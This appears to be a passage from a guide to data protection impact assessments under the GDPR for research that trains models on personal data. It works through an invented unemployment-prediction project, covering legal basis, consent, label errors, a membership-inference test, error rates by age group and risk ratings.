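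The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives more technical help. It addressed the EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) to the EU's own institutions, which follow a separate regulation with a nearly identical fairness principle. The EDPS accepts the EDPB's broad definition, but for the purposes of the guidance it treats fairness as a duty to identify, measure and reduce bias. It describes five sources of bias:

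- Errors and gaps in the training data.
- Training data that misrepresent the population or reflect past inequality.
- Overfitting, where a model learns the details of its training data too closely and may effectively memorise them.
- The design of the algorithm. For example, COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending, wrongly assumed a straight-line relationship between some inputs and the result.
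- People misreading the output, such as a doctor who takes a score of 0.8 as a definite diagnosis.

The list is a good start for testing a model, but a team that relied on it alone to assess fairness would not check whether the people in the data had been free to refuse. The EDPS also warns against treating the guidance as a set of compliance rules.

### An invented project: predicting long-term unemployment

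Suppose a public university and a start-up want to predict which newly registered job seekers will still be unemployed a year later. A regional employment office would supply 60,000 past benefit records. The university wants to publish a paper, and the start-up wants to release the model for other employment offices to download. The findings and figures below are invented.

The two partners plan the study together, so they are probably joint controllers and must agree on their responsibilities, for example who answers requests from job seekers. The EDPB asks joint controllers to document this agreement, particularly in partnerships between public and private bodies. The employment office is responsible for its own decision to hand over the records.

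**Is it research?** The partners compare the protocol, the contract and the start-up's business plan with the EDPB's six draft factors. The study has a sound method and ethical approval, but the contract lets the start-up block publication for any reason, which undermines the researchers' independence. The partners replace the veto with a 30-day period in which the start-up can ask for trade secrets to be removed. The start-up also wanted its own copy of the records for a commercial version. The research rules would not cover that separate purpose, so the start-up gives up the copy and its staff work in the university's secure environment instead.

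**Is consent a sound legal basis?** The office suggests adding a consent box to the benefit form. In a trial, 194 of 200 job seekers tick it. The team then interviews 20 of them and finds that 11 thought a refusal might affect their payments. It therefore drops consent and discards the trial forms. It has to do this now because, under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, a controller cannot switch to another legal basis later if the consent turns out to be invalid.

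The university can rely on its public task if a law provides for it. The start-up can do so only if the law covers its activities too, and otherwise needs a legitimate interest that passes the balancing test. The partners also need a national research law for the health data in the records, and the office needs legal authority to share the records. If no law lets the office share them, the project cannot go ahead, however good its safeguards are. The university could still ask for anonymous summary tables and do a more modest study.

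**Would job seekers expect this use of their data?** When people registered, the office told them it would use their data for "statistics". The team discusses its plan with 24 job seekers. Most accept a university study of unemployment, but hardly any had expected a start-up to be involved or the data to include advisers' notes. The notes contain remarks about drinking and failed marriages, so the team leaves the notes out.

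The office then writes to all 63,000 people whose records would be suitable. The letter names the start-up, explains the model and gives people six weeks to opt out, with no reason required. One of the 24 had asked whether advisers would see who refused, so replies go to a separate statistics unit that does not share them with advisers. About 3,000 people opt out, leaving 60,000.

### Testing the data and the model

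The EDPS recommends setting a quality threshold and checking a sample of the data against it. The team decides to accept 5% wrong labels and checks 300 people whom the records count as having left unemployment. Of these, 60 (20%) had not found work but had retired, fallen ill or stopped looking to care for a relative. A model trained on these labels would learn that carers do well without help. The office also records why people leave its register, and the team uses those reasons to correct the labels.

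The EDPS suggests replacing wrong or missing values with an average or with values from similar records, but this needs care here. Many job seekers with foreign qualifications have no education level on file, and an average would assign them a level they don't have. The team therefore records the level as unknown.

**Is the harm justified?** The EDPS also advises checking whether something simpler than machine learning would work. On a pilot sample of 6,000 records, a basic statistical model with 12 fields finds 61% of the people who stayed unemployed. A neural network with 85 fields finds 74% when it selects the same number of people, and it does equally well with 30 fields. The gain is large enough to justify the network, but the other 55 fields don't improve the result, so the team doesn't request them for the remaining records.

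The team trains the network on 48,000 records and keeps 12,000 for testing. Then it simulates an attack by someone, such as a former employer, who knows a good deal about a person and wants to find out whether her record was in the training data. Everyone in the data has claimed benefits, so confirming that her record was there would reveal that she has too. With a threshold that wrongly picks out one in 1,000 people outside the training data, the attack correctly identifies 2% of the people in it, or 960 people. The team retrains the network with two of the EDPS's measures against overfitting, stopping training earlier and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The attack now identifies 0.5%, or 240 people, which is still five times the rate for people outside the training data.

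The team therefore cannot call the model anonymous, and publishing its weights (the numbers the network has learned) would mean publishing personal data. It releases the code without the weights. This makes the paper harder to verify, so the university lets approved researchers test the model in its secure environment.

**Does it discriminate?** Before testing, the team had decided that the share of people the model misses should differ by no more than ten percentage points between age groups. These are the results for the 12,000 test records:

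| | Under 55 | 55 and over |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 9,600 | 2,400 |
| Still unemployed after a year | 1,920 | 1,080 |
| Missed by the model | 672 (35%) | 108 (10%) |
| No longer unemployed after a year | 7,680 | 1,320 |
| Wrongly flagged by the model | 768 (10%) | 528 (40%) |

The model is right about 83% of the time overall, but it fails the team's test by a wide margin. Which group is harmed depends on how an employment office uses the result. If flagged people get extra training, younger people lose out, because the model misses more of those who need it. If the office withholds help from flagged people, older people lose out, because the model wrongly flags four in ten of those who would have found work. Either group could use the same table to argue that the model is unfair to them, which is what Kasirzadeh and Clifford mean when they call fairness dependent on context.

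Deleting age would hardly help, because it can be inferred from the year someone left school. The team reports both kinds of error in the paper and states that nobody should use the model to decide who gets support. The start-up now has a second reason to abandon the downloadable version. The team also wants to compare people with and without disabilities. It needs to rely on the national research law for that too, and stores the disability labels apart from the other data.

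**Does it exploit anyone?** The team no longer relies on consent, so job seekers are no longer under pressure to agree, but it still has to look at who could profit from their weakness. The start-up's plan includes a version for lenders, who could use it to target or refuse people likely to stay out of work. The partners drop this version, and their licence for the code forbids its use in lending, letting and recruitment. A lender might ignore the licence, but it would have only the method, not the weights or the records.

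The 24 job seekers each received €60 for their time. In some benefit systems that counts as income and reduces the next payment, so the team had first asked the office to confirm that the €60 would not reduce their benefits. The university also presents the results to associations of unemployed people. Research ethics supports sharing results in this way, but the GDPR does not require it.

### Rating the risk that remains

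The EDPS defines risk as likelihood multiplied by impact, and illustrates this with a matrix that has four levels of each. The team fills in its own matrix before it requests the records, and updates it after each test.

| Harm | Severity | Risk under the original plan | Measure | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone learns from the model that a person claimed benefits | Significant | Very high (likelihood high) | Keep the weights in the secure environment | Medium (unlikely) |
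| The paper stigmatises older job seekers | Limited | High (likelihood high) | Explain the errors and their likely causes | Medium (likelihood low) |
| An office uses the model to withdraw support | Very significant | Very high (likelihood low) | Give offices neither scores nor weights | Very high (unlikely) |

In the last row, the measure reduces the likelihood but not the risk, because the matrix puts every very significant harm in the top category however unlikely it is. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a different result. On a scale of 1 to 4, an unlikely but very significant harm scores 1 × 4 = 4, the same as a very likely but very limited one, whereas the matrix rates the first as very high and the second as medium. A team that multiplies the scores in a spreadsheet will therefore underrate unlikely but very significant harms.

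Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. It uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. Rating most risks low is not a defence either, as FC Barcelona was fined under Article 35 after rating 14 of 17 risks low (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*).

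The EDPS leaves the final rating to each organisation, so the team could argue that a very unlikely harm is acceptable. Instead, it takes the safer course of consulting the supervisory authority about the period before it deletes the weights, which it plans to do once other researchers have checked the results. The authority has eight weeks to reply and can extend this by six, so the team should allow at least 14 weeks before it needs the records.

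### Questions for other projects

The same questions apply to most projects that train models on personal data, though the evidence will differ.

| Question | Evidence | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Protocol, contract, publication terms | A partner can block publication | Remove the veto; separate commercial uses |
| Is the legal basis sound? | Statute, consent trial, interviews | Almost nobody refuses | Use another basis and offer an opt-out, or stop |
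| Would people expect it? | Past notices, talks with those affected | Surprise at a partner or type of data | Tell people first; drop the data |
| Is the harm justified? | Simpler baseline, test attacks | Extra data add nothing; the model reveals people | Cut fields; withhold the weights |
| Does it discriminate? | Label checks, errors by group | One average score for everyone | Correct the data; restrict the use |
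| Does it exploit anyone? | Business plan, payment terms | Profit from people's hardship | Exclude those uses; pay fairly |
| What risk remains? | Ratings before and after each measure | A severe harm disappears in an average | Remove the cause or consult the regulator |

### Who should review it

If the controller has a data protection officer, it must ask the officer for advice on the DPIA. Public universities must have an officer, but a small start-up might not have one. The officer gives an independent opinion and cannot also run the project, because in *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) the Court of Justice held that an officer may not hold a post that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes data.

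An ethics board asks different questions, such as whether the study is worth doing and how it treats participants. Many boards have no member who can judge a test for memorised data, so the university should add an outside statistician for this project. Representatives of job seekers, for instance from a welfare advice centre, are more likely to notice practical problems, and the team should consult them while it can still change the contract. Under the EDPB-endorsed guidelines on DPIAs, a controller that goes against the representatives' views should record why.

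These reviewers cannot approve the project on the partners' behalf, because the controllers remain responsible. But their written comments are the best available answer to the objection that the controllers are assessing their own project. Although the GDPR does not require the team to publish a summary of the DPIA, doing so would let others comment too.

### When to repeat it

Article 35 requires the controller to review the assessment at least when the risk changes. For this project, the team should reopen it if:

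- a new partner wants access, or the university wants to add records from another region
- researchers publish a stronger attack on models of this type
- a recession changes who stays unemployed, so that the old error rates no longer hold
- the EDPB finalises its research guidelines, or legislators adopt the Digital Omnibus

If an employment office later asks to use the model for real decisions, it would need its own DPIA even if the university reopened the research one, because the office would be processing different people's data for a different purpose. It may also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights under the AI Act, a duty that begins on 2 December 2027. Given the test results above, the university should refuse to hand over the model, which it had told everyone not to use in this way.
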